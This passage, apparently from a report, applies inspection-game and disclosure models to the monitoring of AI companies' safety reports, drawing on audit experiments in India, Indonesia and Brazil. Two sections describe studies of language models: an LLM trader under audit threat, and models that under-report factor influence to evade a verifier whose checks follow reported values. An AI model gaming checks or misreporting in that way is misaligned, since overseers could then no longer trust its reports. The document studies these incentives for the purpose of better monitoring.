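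Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits. That is hard to reconcile with their own formula, since 30% is well below 67%. Violations also stayed below 1% without any audits when the gain was 1 and the loss was 2. The risk manager rejected borderline proposals that came without checkable claims, and the trader may have been reluctant to lie, as Bańka and Chudziak partly acknowledge by listing the model's alignment training among their limitations. The experiment is at best weak evidence that audits deter violations.

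### When the monitor decides whether to check

So far p has been fixed. In practice, a monitor decides when to check, and a monitor who expects honest reports has little reason to do so.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating another decision-maker's behavior as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella needs only the probability of rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are making their own decision, partly by guessing what drivers will do.

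When the game is applied to reporting, a monitor pays c to check a report and gains b from catching a false one. A check always reveals the truth, and exposure cancels the developer's gain from misreporting. If the developer were always honest, the monitor would stop checking to save money. The developer would then start to misreport, the monitor would start checking again, and the developer would go back to being honest. No fixed choice by either side is stable, so each has to be unpredictable.

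Let m be the probability that the developer misreports. A check brings the monitor mb − c on average. If this is positive the monitor always checks, and if it is negative the monitor never does. The monitor will mix the two only if mb − c = 0, so

m = c/b.

If a check costs 1 and a catch is worth 5, the developer misreports 20% of the time. The monitor checks with probability V/(V + L), which makes the developer indifferent between honesty and misreporting.

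The formula for m does not include the fine, L. With V at $100 million, raising L from $1 million to $900 million reduces checking from 99% to 10%, but the developer still misreports 20% of the time. Tsebelis states the general result that changing the penalty affects how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often crimes occur. Exposures would fall from about 20 per 100 reports to 2, and an observer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the larger fine had made companies honest.

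To reduce misreporting in this game, the monitor's costs or rewards have to change. Halving the cost of a check, perhaps by giving evaluators better access to the model, would reduce misreporting from 20% to 10%. Raising the value of a catch from 5 to 20 instead would reduce it to 5%. A larger penalty can also help if it makes a catch more valuable to the monitor. A journalist, for example, may gain more from exposing a false claim that costs a company a fortune than one that leads to a small fine.

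Neither side mixes in two cases. If a check costs more than a catch is worth, the monitor never checks and the developer always misreports. The developer also always misreports if it keeps its gain when caught and L is smaller than V, as with the $1 million fine. The monitor then checks every report and catches every false one, but doesn't deter the developer from misreporting.

Tsebelis's result is controversial. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, recounts two objections that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen raised in 1992. They argued that people usually choose how far to break a rule, so it is misleading to model a simple choice between obeying and offending. They also argued that police can announce a policy and stick to it.

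Franckx examined the first of these by letting an offender choose among several levels of spending on compliance, while the inspector still could not commit to an inspection rate. Small changes in the fines had no effect on how often the offender chose each level, as Tsebelis would expect, but large changes could move the offender to different levels. This suggests that a modest increase in a fine might have no effect on an AI company's reporting, while a very large one might lead the company to report mildly flattering results instead of invented ones.

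### Committing to a rate of checking

The objection about announced policies is more important for the design of monitoring. Suppose a regulator announces that it will check 11% of reports, chosen at random, and everyone believes it. With a gain of $100 million and a loss of $900 million, misreporting loses money on average at any rate above 10%, so the developer reports honestly. It faces a fixed probability, much as the person without an umbrella does. A larger penalty is useful again because it reduces how many reports the regulator must check. If the loss were only a $1 million fine, the regulator would have to check more than 99% of reports.

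Committing to a rate of checks can save the regulator a lot. Suppose each false report does the regulator 20 units of harm whether or not it is caught, a check costs 1 unit, and catching a false report is worth 5. Without commitment, the developer misreports 20% of the time and the regulator loses an average of 4 units per report. If the regulator commits to checking 11% of reports, it spends an average of 0.11 units per report and suffers no harm, because the developer no longer misreports.

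Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term leadership for an inspector announcing a strategy and being bound by it, which they describe as a natural idea for inspections. But when deterrence works, checks find nothing. An official who has checked hundreds of honest reports will be tempted to spend the money on something else, and once the developer suspects this, the announcement no longer deters. A legal duty to check, a protected budget or a public record of the random draw would make the announcement easier to believe. A newspaper that investigates when it gets a tip can hardly commit itself in this way.

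Deterrence can also fail when inspections run out. Von Stengel describes a game over many periods in which an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, but only while some inspections remain. An evaluator with funding for three checks a year would therefore be wise not to let developers know when it has used the third.

Commitment can also be a disadvantage. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (Leshem and Tabbach) compares an enforcer who commits first with one who waits to see how much wrongdoing there is and then responds. It studies cases where enforcement can repair the harm. A correction published before customers sign contracts is one such repair, so a monitor may want to keep some capacity for urgent cases.

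### Monitors who earn only from catches

A monitor that can commit to a rate of checking may choose one too low to deter misreporting. With the same numbers, suppose the monitor gains 5 from each false report it catches and is not harmed by false reports. If it announces an 11% rate, the developer is honest and the monitor loses 0.11 per report. If it announces 9%, the developer always misreports and the monitor earns 0.09 × (5 − 1), or 0.36 per report, so it does better by allowing the misreporting.

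*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops Polinsky's 1980 argument that private law enforcers who earn money from each violation they detect may avoid intense monitoring, because strong deterrence would cut their income. Watchdog groups and journalists have a weaker version of this incentive, since they usually care about more than how many violations they catch.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a proposed "regulatory market" for AI, in which the government sets safety targets and companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies observe that decision and then either always develop safely, never do so, or do so only when the regulator has invested. The model concerns unsafe development, but a company deciding whether to publish a false report faces much the same choice.

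Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty goes only to regulators that catch an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that a regulator missed an unsafe company.

In their main example, investing costs the regulator 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a regulator that doesn't invest has no chance of catching one. The payment is 1.2. These figures give the following profits.

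| What companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, no investment | Vigilant payment, regulator invests | Vigilant payment, no investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The top row matters most because it shows companies that respond to monitoring. Under a bounty, a regulator that invests deters all the companies, so it earns no bounty and loses 1. It therefore doesn't invest, and the companies are unsafe. Raising the bounty doesn't help, since the regulator can't collect it when companies behave. Under the vigilant payment, a regulator that invests keeps the 1.2 payment and makes a profit of 0.2, while one that doesn't invest loses the whole payment.

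The general condition for the vigilant payment g is

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²),

where r_l and r_h are a regulator's profits without and with investment, before the payment, and p_l is the detection probability without investment. The square seems to arise because a regulator oversees two competing companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both. In the example the payment must exceed 1. If a lazy regulator could catch each unsafe company half the time, it would have to exceed 1.33, because laziness would be less likely to cost the regulator its payment.

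A bounty can work when companies can't adjust to the monitor's effort. If companies are unsafe whatever happens, any bounty above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, makes the monitor's investment worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that bounties may be attractive in the short run, when unsafe behaviour is rampant. The same reasoning suggests a use for bounties in checking old reports, since a company can't respond to a monitor's better tools this year by making last year's system card honest. For future reports, a bounty is a poor choice if companies can see how hard monitors are looking.

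The vigilant payment works only if the government can find out what the regulator missed, which requires some monitoring capacity of its own. The regulator's detection must also be good enough to change what companies do. If companies will be unsafe anyway, investing leaves the regulator 0.57 worse off, so it stops investing.

Safe behaviour by companies can also remove a regulator's incentive to invest, as the bottom row shows. Once every company is always safe, a regulator earns 1.2 without investing and only 0.2 if it invests. In simulations where 50 regulators and 50 companies copied whatever had worked for others, some regulators became less vigilant and unsafe behaviour returned. Vigilant payments still did much better than bounties, which barely changed anyone's behaviour.

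Bova and colleagues also warn against making the payment or the detection rate too high. In their model, some safety precautions slow development by more than the risk justifies, and a very effective regulator will punish companies for skipping even those. They find that a detection rate of about 60% brings companies' choices closest to what society would prefer. This objection is weaker for misreporting, because false reports about safety rarely seem to benefit society.

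Their warning about reputation applies to AI watchdogs. A rating system that gives the most credit to whoever finds the most violations works like a bounty and tempts monitors to exaggerate. Bova and colleagues would reward truthfulness instead, which could mean giving a watchdog as much credit for a careful report that a company kept its promises as for one that it broke them.

### Collusion between the auditor and the company

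A monitor that finds a false report may agree to keep quiet. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) added this possibility to the theory of law enforcement, with examples such as a building inspector who takes a bribe to ignore a violation. Jean Tirole had set out the standard model of such deals inside organisations in 1986. In his model, a supervisor can obtain proof of something the owner wants to know about a worker, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it.

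Suppose an auditor can prove that a company's report is false and would receive a reward of w for disclosing it. If disclosure cancelled the company's gain, V, and led to a fine, L, it would cost the company V + L. Whenever w is less than V + L, the company could pay the auditor an amount that would leave both better off than disclosure. With a gain of $100 million, a fine of $1 million and a reward of $5 million, any payment between $5 million and $101 million would achieve this. To prevent such a deal through the reward alone, the government would have to offer the auditor at least $101 million.

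A larger fine deters misreporting when auditors are honest, but it also increases the amount a company would pay a dishonest auditor to stay silent. If L rises to $900 million, the company would pay up to $1 billion.

One remedy is a second check by someone outside the deal. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a version of this in 1993, with an internal auditor who may collude with a firm's manager and a costlier external auditor who won't. Suppose the second check uncovers the hidden report with probability k, and the first auditor then pays a penalty F. The company will now pay at most (1 − k)(V + L) for silence, because silence may not last. The auditor will want at least w + kF. They can't agree if

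w + kF ≥ (1 − k)(V + L).

Suppose the reward is still $5 million and the fine $1 million, and F is $70 million. If k is 20%, the company will pay up to $80.8 million and the auditor will accept $19 million, so a deal is easy. If k is 60%, the company will pay at most $40.4 million and the auditor wants at least $47 million, so the deal fails. To prevent a deal, the second check must be likely, though not certain, and the auditor must have a lot to lose. Small evaluation organisations may not have $70 million to lose.

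An auditor's hope of being rehired can have the same effect as a bribe. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to private regulators who seem likely to assess them favourably. Changing who selects and pays the auditor would weaken this incentive, and an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that idea.

### The news media as a regulator

In 2025 two overlapping groups of researchers modelled what happens when users rely on the media to learn which AI products are safe. Both used evolutionary game theory, in which people gradually copy strategies that have worked well for others.

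*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models two populations, developers and users. A developer makes either a safe product or a cheaper, unsafe one. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of news outlet. A careful outlet correctly identifies whether a product is safe with probability q, but following it costs the user something. A careless outlet is free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

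Only the followers of careful outlets give a developer any reason to be safe, because all other users treat safe and unsafe products alike. A follower adopts a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If x is the share of users who follow careful outlets, B is the value of a sale and s is the extra cost of safety, safe development pays when

x(2q − 1)B > s.

In one set of simulations, B was 0.4, s was 0.1 and q, the outlets' accuracy, was 0.9. With these values, at least 31% of users must follow careful outlets. If the outlets were right only 70% of the time, the share would have to be about 63%. At 60% accuracy, it would not be enough even if every user followed them.

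In the same simulations, a user gained 0.4 from a safe product and lost 0.8 from an unsafe one, and following a careful outlet reduced the user's payoff by 0.05. A user does best to follow the outlet when between about 30% and 88% of products are safe. Below that range it is better to refuse every product, and above it following the outlet isn't worthwhile because almost every product is safe.

This produces a cycle in which careful reporting makes developers safer, users stop paying for it and adopt whatever is released, and unsafe developers exploit their trust until reporting becomes valuable again. As in the inspection game, monitoring that deters unsafe behavior also reduces the demand for monitoring. The model can also settle permanently into a state where every developer is unsafe and every user refuses to adopt. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting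 points, and 38.6% of them ended this way. In smaller simulated populations, where a few people kept trying new strategies at random, safe development could recover even from that state.

Safe development depended on costs as well as accuracy. It broke down when following a careful outlet cost a user more than about 0.35, or when safety cost a developer more than about 0.25. Each user in the model follows only one outlet. The outlets are never biased, so the model leaves out the self-interested monitors that Cameron and Gordon studied.

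Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, make the media's effort part of the model and add government regulators. A commentator can pay to investigate and always be right, or guess and be wrong with some probability. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. Investigation pays when

y × w × (R + D) > C,

where y is the share of users who follow commentators, w is the chance that a guess is wrong, R is the reputational gain from being right, D is the damage from being wrong and C is the cost of investigating. If everyone follows commentators and a guess is wrong half the time, the reputational stakes R + D must be more than twice the cost of an investigation. If only half the users follow them, the stakes must be more than four times the cost. When the stakes are too low, accurate reporting collapses and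 unsafe development increases.

In the version of the model where commentators investigate developers, users refuse unsafe products. Developers of those products earn nothing, so developers become safe without effective government regulation. Regulators then don't invest in enforcement, because media scrutiny already keeps developers safe. That could be dangerous if reporting later declined, because nobody else would be ready to take over. If commentators investigate regulators instead, government enforcement remains necessary.

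Balabanova and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, much as the theory predicts. But the researchers listed the payoffs in the instructions, so this mainly tests whether the models can follow explicit incentives.

### Users who can walk away

Deterrence doesn't require a fine in either media model, because users can refuse the product. In the numerical examples of Balabanova and colleagues, a developer saves 0.5 by being unsafe and loses a sale worth 4 if users find out. The developer keeps the saving even if it is caught, so the condition is pL ≥ V with V = 0.5 and L = 4. A detection probability of 12.5% is therefore enough to deter unsafe development. The loss is eight times the gain, whereas the $1 million fine was a hundredth of the gain.

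Exposure quickly becomes a weaker deterrent if some users stay. If monitors expose 30% of unsafe products, about 42% of users would have to leave after an exposure to make safety worthwhile for the developer. If only 10% would leave, even certain exposure would not deter the developer, which would lose 0.4 after saving 0.5 on safety. Businesses that have built their own products around one company's model, or signed long contracts for it, may find it expensive to leave. They may also have no better alternative if the company's rivals make similar claims.

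Users must also care about what the monitor exposes. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say their model covers harm to the person using the product, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation, but not harm to the rest of society. A false claim that a model can't help make a biological weapon risks the second kind of harm. Most of the developer's customers would find the product as useful after the exposure as before it, so most of the developer's loss would have to come from regulators, courts or investors.

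## Models of when monitoring leads to silence

Instead of publishing a true or false report, a company that fears exposure can publish nothing, or it can publish its good results and withhold the bad ones, which is known as selective disclosure. Economists have studied both choices since the early 1980s, mostly for companies that sell goods or shares. The models below assume hard information, meaning that a company can withhold its results but can't lie about them. What the company gains by staying silent depends on how outsiders interpret its silence.

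### Why silence should fail

Suppose every AI developer has run the same safety test, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Customers treat an unpublished score as the average of the scores they think are unpublished. If nobody published, customers would treat every score as 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would publish. The remaining unpublished scores would then average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

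Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume the worst about it. The salesman then does best to disclose everything, even without the threat of a penalty. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman also set out the argument in 1981.

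Vague statements should fail for the same reason. In Milgrom's model, the salesman can be as vague as he likes as long as he tells the truth. A developer with a score of 90 could truthfully say that it scored at least 60, but a sceptical customer would treat this as a score of 60, so the developer would do better to give its actual score. Likewise, a customer who reads only that a model passed its safety tests should assume that the tests were the easiest ones that fit that description.

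The argument is weaker when disclosure has downsides. A developer that leaves out the details of a biological weapons test may be trying to avoid helping someone build a weapon, and customers can't easily tell this apart from hiding a bad score.

### When outsiders can't tell whether a company ran the test

Customers often don't know whether a developer has a result to withhold. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that managers hold back information that would move the share price without changing future earnings, such as earnings forecasts, because investors can't be sure the managers have any.

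Suppose only 75% of the developers in the example ran the test, and customers can't tell which ones. A developer with a low score can now pass as one that never tested. Developers publish only if they scored above about 33. The silent group then consists of the 25% of developers that never ran the test, whose models would average 50, and another 25% that are hiding scores averaging about 17. Together they average about 33, so a developer with a lower score gains by keeping quiet.

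If θ is the share of developers that have the result, the cut-off in this example is

100 × √(1 − θ) / (1 + √(1 − θ)).

The score below which developers stay silent is 41 when half of them ran the test, and it falls only to 9 when 99% did. Even a little doubt about whether a developer has a result is enough to let those with the worst results stay silent.

Knowing that a company ran the test may not be enough either. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and stays silent about a bad one, and the buyer can't rule out that the test was inconclusive. AI developers could plausibly use this excuse, since Anthropic has said that some models approached its danger thresholds without definitely crossing them.

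### Punishing selective disclosure

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, added a monitor to this kind of model. They define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad. One of their examples is a US government programme that let electricity companies report greenhouse gas emissions project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Companies outside the programme cut their emissions over the same period. An AI developer has similar freedom to choose which benchmarks to include in a launch announcement.

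In the model, an activist investigates any company that publishes a success without accounting for the rest of its record. He penalises the company if he can prove it knew of a failure and hid it. He doesn't punish failure itself, and he leaves silent companies alone. Lyon and Maxwell chose this rule because they thought activists often behave this way. For example, BP publicised its efforts on global warming and activists denounced it at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, while Exxon, an outspoken climate sceptic, attracted less attention.

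Suppose a developer has one good test result and one bad one. Publishing both is worth 50 to the developer. Publishing only the good one is worth 70, minus a penalty of 60 if an activist monitor catches the omission. If the probability of detection is p, publishing only the good result is worth 70 − 60p on average, so the developer does better by publishing both once p exceeds 1/3.

If silence is worth 40, the developer will publish both results at any detection probability above 1/3. If silence is worth 55, the developer will withdraw the good result and publish nothing once that probability exceeds 1/4. Increasing detection or the penalty further can't make it publish both, because silence carries no penalty and is still worth 5 more than publishing both. The two cases differ only in how outsiders interpret silence, which determines its value to the developer.

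### Which companies fall silent

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the value of silence depends on what investors already believe. A company has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability r. The manager learns the outcome of each with probability θ. Investors know r and θ, but not the outcomes or which of them the manager has learned.

The activist's threat matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. A manager who knows only of successes publishes them, and one who knows only of failures says nothing.

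The table applies their formulas to two companies with such a mixed record. A success is worth 100 and a failure 0, and θ is 50%.

| Investors' expected success rate | Expected penalty | Value of publishing only the success | Value of publishing both | Value of silence | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 108 | 100 | 67 | Only the success |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 67 | Both |
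| 80% | 25 | 142 | 100 | 133 | Only the success |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 100 | 127 | Nothing |

Both companies hide the failure when the expected penalty is low. When the penalty rises to 100, the company with the weaker reputation publishes everything and the one with the stronger reputation publishes nothing. Investors already expect the more reputable company to succeed, so it gains little by announcing a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure.

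At an expected penalty of 100 or more, selective disclosure never benefits a company. Companies with mixed records then publish both results if their expected success rate, r, is below 1/(2 − θ) and publish nothing if it is above. When θ is 50%, the cut-off is 67%. At a lower penalty, companies with intermediate success rates may disclose selectively, and some of them choose at random between that and one of the other options. Companies with very low expected success rates may disclose everything even under a small penalty. At an expected penalty of 25, for example, those with a rate below 25% do so.

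A stronger threat therefore reduces greenwash but may also reduce how much information companies publish. Lyon and Maxwell find that companies are most likely to stay silent when they have good prospects and incomplete knowledge of their own record. The AI equivalent would be a developer with a good reputation for safety that had run only some of the relevant tests. If its transparency score fell or it weakened its safety framework, outside scrutiny might be part of the cause.

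The evidence for this theory is uneven. Major oil companies doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, which Lyon and Maxwell attribute to greater scrutiny of the whole industry. The longer discussions were not necessarily franker, however, and the case supports only the prediction that scrutiny increases disclosure. Their evidence for the prediction of silence comes mainly from interviews in which many managers worried that publicising their good works would look self-serving.

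Some companies may also have too much to gain from publicity to fall silent. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, which summarises a later study by Lyon, reports that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. Many AI developers are growing quickly and need customers and investors to notice their results.

The activist in the model also follows a fixed rule, whereas a real watchdog group can change its targets. If a group criticised silent companies as harshly as those that disclose selectively, companies would gain less by staying silent, and more of them would disclose fully.

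### When admitting a problem attracts the inspector

Monitors can also encourage silence by concentrating on the problems a company admits. The clearest analysis of this concerns language models' explanations rather than company reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a model answers a question and then reports how much each part of the input influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier replaces one part at a time to see whether the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared difference between the reported and measured influence.

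The verifier can run only a few trials, so its measurements are imprecise and even a truthful report loses points on average. Suppose replacing a sentence changes the answer half the time, and the verifier tries three replacements. When checked, a truthful report of 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 points, while a false report of 0 loses 0.333. The truthful report therefore does better if the verifier checks every sentence at the same rate. But if it checks sentences in proportion to their reported influence, it never checks a sentence reported as 0, so the false report loses no points.

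Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for an imaginary, perfectly rational model. When checks were proportional to reported influence, the model reported 36.9% of the factors as having no influence when they did, but it always reported truthfully when checks didn't depend on the report. Spreading 10% of the checks evenly, regardless of the report, restored truthful reporting to about 98%. A bonus for each reported factor that the verifier checked instead gave the model a reason to exaggerate factors that had no influence.

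Five real language models followed these incentives closely when told the payoff of each possible report. They adapted much less when given only a description of the checking rule and left to work out the payoffs themselves. A company's lawyers and managers might do better at this, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

The same problem could arise if watchdog groups and journalists pursued every risk mentioned in a system card and ignored the risks it left out. An honest developer would then face more hostile questions, and sometimes mistaken accusations, than one that had said less. Monitors could reduce this penalty for candour by choosing some investigations from a fixed list of risks, whether or not the developer had mentioned them.

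### Mandatory reports and records of tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points to the benefits of mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting in clinical trials and aviation, but its simulation doesn't test remedies for silence. The simulated market has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of consumers. The evaluator publishes scores for every developer, so none of them can choose silence. The case study compares public benchmarks with benchmarks whose questions and weightings are private. The private ones narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction in most cases and widened it in a few. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions.

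In the simpler models, a duty to report can replace silence with selective disclosure unless there is enough checking to support it. In the example where silence was worth 55, a developer facing a 40% chance of detection would publish nothing if reporting were voluntary. If the law ruled out silence, the developer would publish both results, because selective disclosure would be worth only 46. At a 30% chance of detection, selective disclosure would be worth 52, and the developer would publish only the good result. The law must also specify which results have to be reported, or companies can comply by reporting their best projects, as the electricity companies did.

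Rules on recording tests address outsiders' uncertainty about what a company knows. If developers had to enter each test in a public register before running it, customers and regulators could see when a result was missing. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that companies disclose worse news as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received information. He also found that as this likelihood rises, the company's expected sale price first falls, and increases only once the likelihood is already high. Companies may therefore resist the first steps towards openness about their tests. To deal with inconclusive results, the register would need to include each test's outcome and a rule, set before the test, for what counts as inconclusive.

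Lyon and Maxwell reach a similar conclusion about environmental management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to measure its environmental impact. When investors know that a company has good internal information, they are more suspicious of its silence. Raising θ from 50% to 90% moves the cut-off for silence under a heavy penalty from 67% to 91%, so the company in the table with an 80% success rate would publish both results instead of neither. But a company in the model has no reason to adopt such a system voluntarily, because the system makes bad news harder to hide. This gives governments a reason to encourage or require these systems, although the model leaves out their other benefits, such as better internal control.

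A register of tests could also discourage testing. In the earlier example, where 75% of developers had secretly run the test, a developer that tests can expect a value of about 56, because it can publish a high score and hide a low one, while one that doesn't test gets 33. If a register revealed who had tested and made every score public, both could expect 50, assuming customers had no other reason to distrust developers that skipped the test. Testing would then bring no average gain in reputation to offset its cost. If a rule required developers to run specified tests as well as record them, they could no longer avoid learning their scores.

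## Experiments with audits in other fields

The models show how an audit might change behaviour, but not by how much. Researchers have measured the size of the change in factories in India, villages building roads in Indonesia, and local governments in Brazil and Puerto Rico. In India, Indonesia and Brazil, the audits were assigned at random, so other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results. Puerto Rico's audits followed a routine schedule, so that evidence is weaker.

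### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required an annual audit of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the usual arrangement, the factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could formally disqualify an auditor for a false report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

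Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
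- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories audited under the usual arrangement, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59% of the backchecks exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. If the factories had cut emissions just enough to comply, the backchecks would also have clustered just below the limit.

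Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

The factories' actual pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the heaviest penalties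 if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The experiment shows both deterrence and exposure. Auditors who expected backchecks and no longer depended on the factory for their fee filed fewer false reports. Their more honest reports exposed more violations, and the worst polluters cleaned up, presumably because they expected penalties. The share of reported readings above the limit rose from about 17% to 32% even as the factories were getting cleaner, so a regulator that judged the scheme by reported violations would have thought it a failure.

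Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because without backchecks auditors could take the higher pay and still misreport, and backchecks are less effective if an auditor can still win business by being known as lenient. Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy, since auditors in the new scheme reported sharply higher pollution once that pay began. But it began for all of them at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison was not randomized.

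About 30% of factories filed no report in a given year, with no clear difference between the reformed and usual arrangements. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the usual arrangement the dirtiest factories were especially likely not to file.

### Government auditors and village meetings

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared official audits with monitoring by the people a project was meant to benefit. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road, at an average cost of about $8,900. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that the central government's audit agency was certain to audit them, up from the usual chance of about 4%.

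To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated the sand, rock and gravel in it. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared each road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost during honest construction.

Missing spending was 27.7% in villages that were not promised an audit and 19.2% in villages that were. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method. An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, so the audits were worth their cost on this simple comparison.

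The threat of an audit, rather than any correction the auditors ordered, seems to have reduced theft, which makes this nearly a pure case of deterrence. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages that had already had a preliminary visit from auditors did no better than those still waiting for a first visit.

Olken also tried to strengthen local monitoring in about two-thirds of the villages, chosen at random and independently of which villages were certain to be audited. His team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, and in some villages it attached anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. The table compares the effects on missing spending.

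| Monitoring | Spending examined | Missing without it | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | Main road costs | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | Main road costs | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations | Wages only | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Invitations | Materials only | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Invitations and comment forms, through neighbourhood heads | Main road costs | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| Invitations and comment forms, through schools | Main road costs | 25.2% | 17.9% |

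The invitations' overall effect was small enough to be chance. They roughly halved missing wages, probably because labourers came to defend their own pay, but nobody had a similar personal stake in the gravel. Comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. The forms that neighbourhood heads distributed came back with more favourable comments even though more money was missing, so the heads seem to have given them to people who liked the project.

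The villages' accounts also show that people lie less about what others can easily check. Even in villages without a promised audit, reported prices were almost exactly right, while reported quantities were about 28% too high. Anyone could ask a supplier the price of sand, but engineers had to dig into the road to measure how much sand it contained. The pattern fits the idea that the risk of being caught was already deterring villages from misreporting prices before the experiment began.

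Even when an audit was certain, 19% of spending still went missing, because theft was hard to prove and rarely prosecuted. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts, which are weak evidence of theft. In terms of the deterrence models, the probability of an audit was 100% but the probability of detection was much lower. The main sanction was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and perhaps the loss of the next election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, only about 6% of spending went missing when an audit was certain.

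Some of the corruption may have shifted to forms the auditors weren't checking. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. Olken leans towards calling this favouritism, though he accepts that officials may have hired people they trusted to do the work well.

### A public lottery with legal consequences

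Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends up to two weeks examining how the municipality used federal money. The government publishes the findings online and sends them to bodies that can investigate or prosecute. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the repeat audits to test whether audits had a lasting effect. They found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time. Both groups had the same chance of selection in the lottery.

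Brazilian mayors didn't know how many audit lotteries there would be, and Avis and colleagues think that being audited made them take the risk of another audit more seriously. If the mayors had known the odds, a past audit might not have deterred them. Audits of neighbouring municipalities also had an effect. One additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's own corruption by 7.5% if it had local media to report the news. The Brazilian programme therefore combined exposure and deterrence, since exposing corruption in one municipality could deter mayors nearby.

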